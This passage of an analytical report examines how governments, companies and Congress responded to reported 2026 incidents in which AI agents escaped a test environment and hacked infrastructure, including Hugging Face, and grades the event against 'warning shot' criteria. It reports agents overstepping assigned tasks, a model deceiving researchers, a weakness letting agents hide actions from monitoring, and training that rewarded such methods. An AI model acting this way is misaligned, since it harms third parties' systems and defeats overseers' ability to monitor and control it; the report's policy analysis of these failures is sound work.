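| 30 September | News broke of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry, and subpoenas followed in mid-October | Binding | OpenAI and Anthropic must supply information |
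| 9 October | The Super Intelligence Force told companies to report and repair incidents | Declared mandatory | The Force named no penalty |
| 14 October | Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over consumer protection | Binding if they win | A court has to decide |
| 15 October | The EU's AI Office was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information | Binding | Serious breaches can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

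Each company that slowed its work did so on its own, and OpenAI soon lifted most of its restrictions. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had agents attack its defences, and it fixed the flaws they found. Ending a pause after making repairs doesn't amount to breaking a promise, but OpenAI alone decided when the repairs were good enough, and it told the public about the restart three weeks after it happened.

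The record of earlier repairs gives reason for doubt. The September escape came 23 days after OpenAI resumed its largest training run. In October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified this.

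The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a warning inside a company can work. Gangwar reports that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. In 2025 OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some testers felt uneasy about it, but this time concern about a model's behaviour stopped a release worth a great deal of money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". Its successor came out seven weeks later. The improvements that OpenAI advertised were mostly to documents, spreadsheets and cost, which are little evidence of whether the new model stays within its instructions.

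Governments responded most strongly where officials wanted information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC, which can compel companies to answer, confirmed the subpoenas. Engadget reports that the agency also wants marketing material and statements about privacy, because it is looking for violations of consumer protection law. Such an inquiry could establish that a company misled its customers about safety, but it isn't designed to decide whether a model is too dangerous to train.

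Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first action. On 9 October, the Force called reporting a national security obligation. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Force's head, Jay Clayton, was still citing the visa case eight days later as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. A company could reasonably wonder whether it was already required to report.

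The chain from warning to action broke most clearly at the decision. President Trump believed the incidents were serious enough to need a task force, but he refused to slow development and called the White House accord "morally binding", which gave it no legal force. Clayton likewise wanted companies to keep the government informed without "holding people back". Officials who think losing the race to China is the greater danger can accept everything in OpenAI's report and still decide not to slow development.

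### A bill that would have missed the break-in

The first bill in Congress came on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a very powerful AI system. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

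The bill would not have covered the break-in that prompted its introduction. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it applies to systems a company offers to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The research model was unreleased, and the break-in began during a test. The sponsors introduced the bill so soon after the incident that they had probably drafted much of it beforehand. That would fit John Kingdon's account of policy windows.

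Other bills address the incidents more directly. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a September bill that would set security standards for agents. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make companies civilly and criminally liable when agents they build or run hack something. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

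By early December Congress had passed none of these. Lieu wanted a vote on his bill before the session ended, but it was still in committee on 26 November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety laws, though Trump could veto them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that, according to Lau and colleagues, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. This could help Congress start responding sooner next time, but the caucus has no power to compel anyone to act.

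### Eight criteria for a warning shot

Researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have proposed eight criteria that an event must meet to prompt an effective response. They applied the criteria to possible pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, but not to the 2026 break-ins. The grades below are therefore this report's own, and people who know the same facts could dispute several of them.

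| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened |
| Timely | Probably met | OpenAI could still shut the models down, though nobody knows how long developers will keep that ability |
| Visceral | Not met | The damage was to computers and data, and few people felt it |
| Sudden | Partly met | OpenAI's disclosure was a single moment, but the other cases came out over three months |
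| Unexpected | Partly met | OpenAI calls it the first known attack of its kind, but safety researchers had long predicted such behaviour |
| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI named its own models |
| Provokes backlash against AI development | Partly met | States sued and some executives called for slower progress, but others called for more AI in defence |
| Response available | Partly met | Lawmakers had a bill within days, but it did not fit the case |

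As with the steps of the warning chain, an event can be likely to meet each of the eight criteria but unlikely to meet them all. Meeting one criterion can also make it harder to meet another. A long series of small incidents makes people more likely to see at least one, but each new incident is less surprising than the last.

The list may be too strict. Few people had felt any harm from the ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so an event doesn't have to be visceral to lead to binding limits. The backlash criterion also makes sense only if the right response is restraint. If the break-ins had led to excellent security rules without changing the pace of development, they would have failed this test, even though anyone who thought the main danger was poor security would have considered the response a success.

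OpenAI's report concludes that organizations urgently need to upgrade their defences and use more AI to protect themselves. This is sensible advice for a company that might be attacked next, but it also makes evidence of danger from AI a reason to buy more of it.

### Did the warning work?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a conference in October that the hacks were "early warning shots" from systems that were not yet very powerful. *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he expected major incidents within a couple of years unless companies and governments did more. At the same event, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for new laws and said the industry had to get over its "allergy" to regulation.

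An optimist could say the warning was already prompting action. Within five months of the break-in, OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model, regulators on two continents had demanded information, and Anthropic had delayed its next large training run. NASA, by contrast, kept flying the shuttle for more than four years after first finding damage to an O-ring.

Some of this might have happened without the break-in, since employees of AI companies were already calling for a slower pace in July. But OpenAI shut down its research models in direct response to it, and Amodei named the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. It is harder for an optimist to show that anyone is safer. The number of known incidents rose during the autumn, and without regular outside audits, no one can tell whether agents were misbehaving more or companies were searching harder.

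### Rogue AI or poor security

Many accounts call the agents "rogue", but others see an ordinary security failure. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files the affair on his blog under "accidental-cyberattacks". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's investigation, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In this view, OpenAI gave capable hacking software impossible tasks in a poorly isolated environment, and the software escaped.

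The agents used passwords that people had left exposed on the internet and exploited software flaws, one of which was already public. OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' models have. When it repeated the test with the normal ChatGPT instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. In the Philadelphia case, Claude's instructions ruled out certain actions but did not clearly forbid submitting forms.

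However, blaming poor security is less reassuring than it sounds. People who warn about AI have mostly predicted that a system would pursue an assigned goal by means its developers never wanted, as happened here, rather than that it would be malicious. Axios reports that some models had received rewards in training after using such methods, so OpenAI's training may have strengthened a habit that better security would not remove.

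A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. Suppose agents attack infrastructure in one in 100 test runs, and normal safeguards cut this to one in 10,000. A company that completes a million similar runs a day should still expect 100 attacks a day. The figures are invented, but they show why a rare fault matters more as companies use more agents.

Calling an agent "rogue" also affects who pays for the damage, because the word can suggest that the agent acted alone and that nobody is to blame. Clayton rejects this, telling developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible." But Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If courts enforce such terms, the developer has less reason to fix a fault that only it understands.

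### Who was ready to hear the warning

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that any event will persuade people by itself. She argues that a warning shot works only if people already know what it would mean, can recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. Otherwise they will probably be confused, blame something else or get used to it.

Elmore gives the example of an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. The first hospitals to report deaths might blame a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. ChatGPT was an effective warning for Elmore herself, although it had harmed nobody. She knew enough about language and computing to infer that machines would surpass human abilities in her lifetime, and months later she left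 her career to campaign.

The response to the break-ins partly supports her. The attack seems to have strengthened what Amodei and Trump each already thought. Amodei, who had feared that AI would escape control, took it as a reason to slow down. Trump still believed that the country had to win a race.

But her argument is hard to test if we judge who was prepared by looking at who was persuaded. Researchers would have to survey the same people about AI before and after an incident to see whether those who already understood the danger changed their minds more, or had little left to learn.

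The attorneys general are a partial exception. They could object to the attack on Hugging Face without a theory of superintelligence because familiar law helped them recognize one part of the danger and gave them a way to act on it. The law also narrowed their response, since a court can make OpenAI pay for a break-in without anyone deciding whether the company should train a more capable model.
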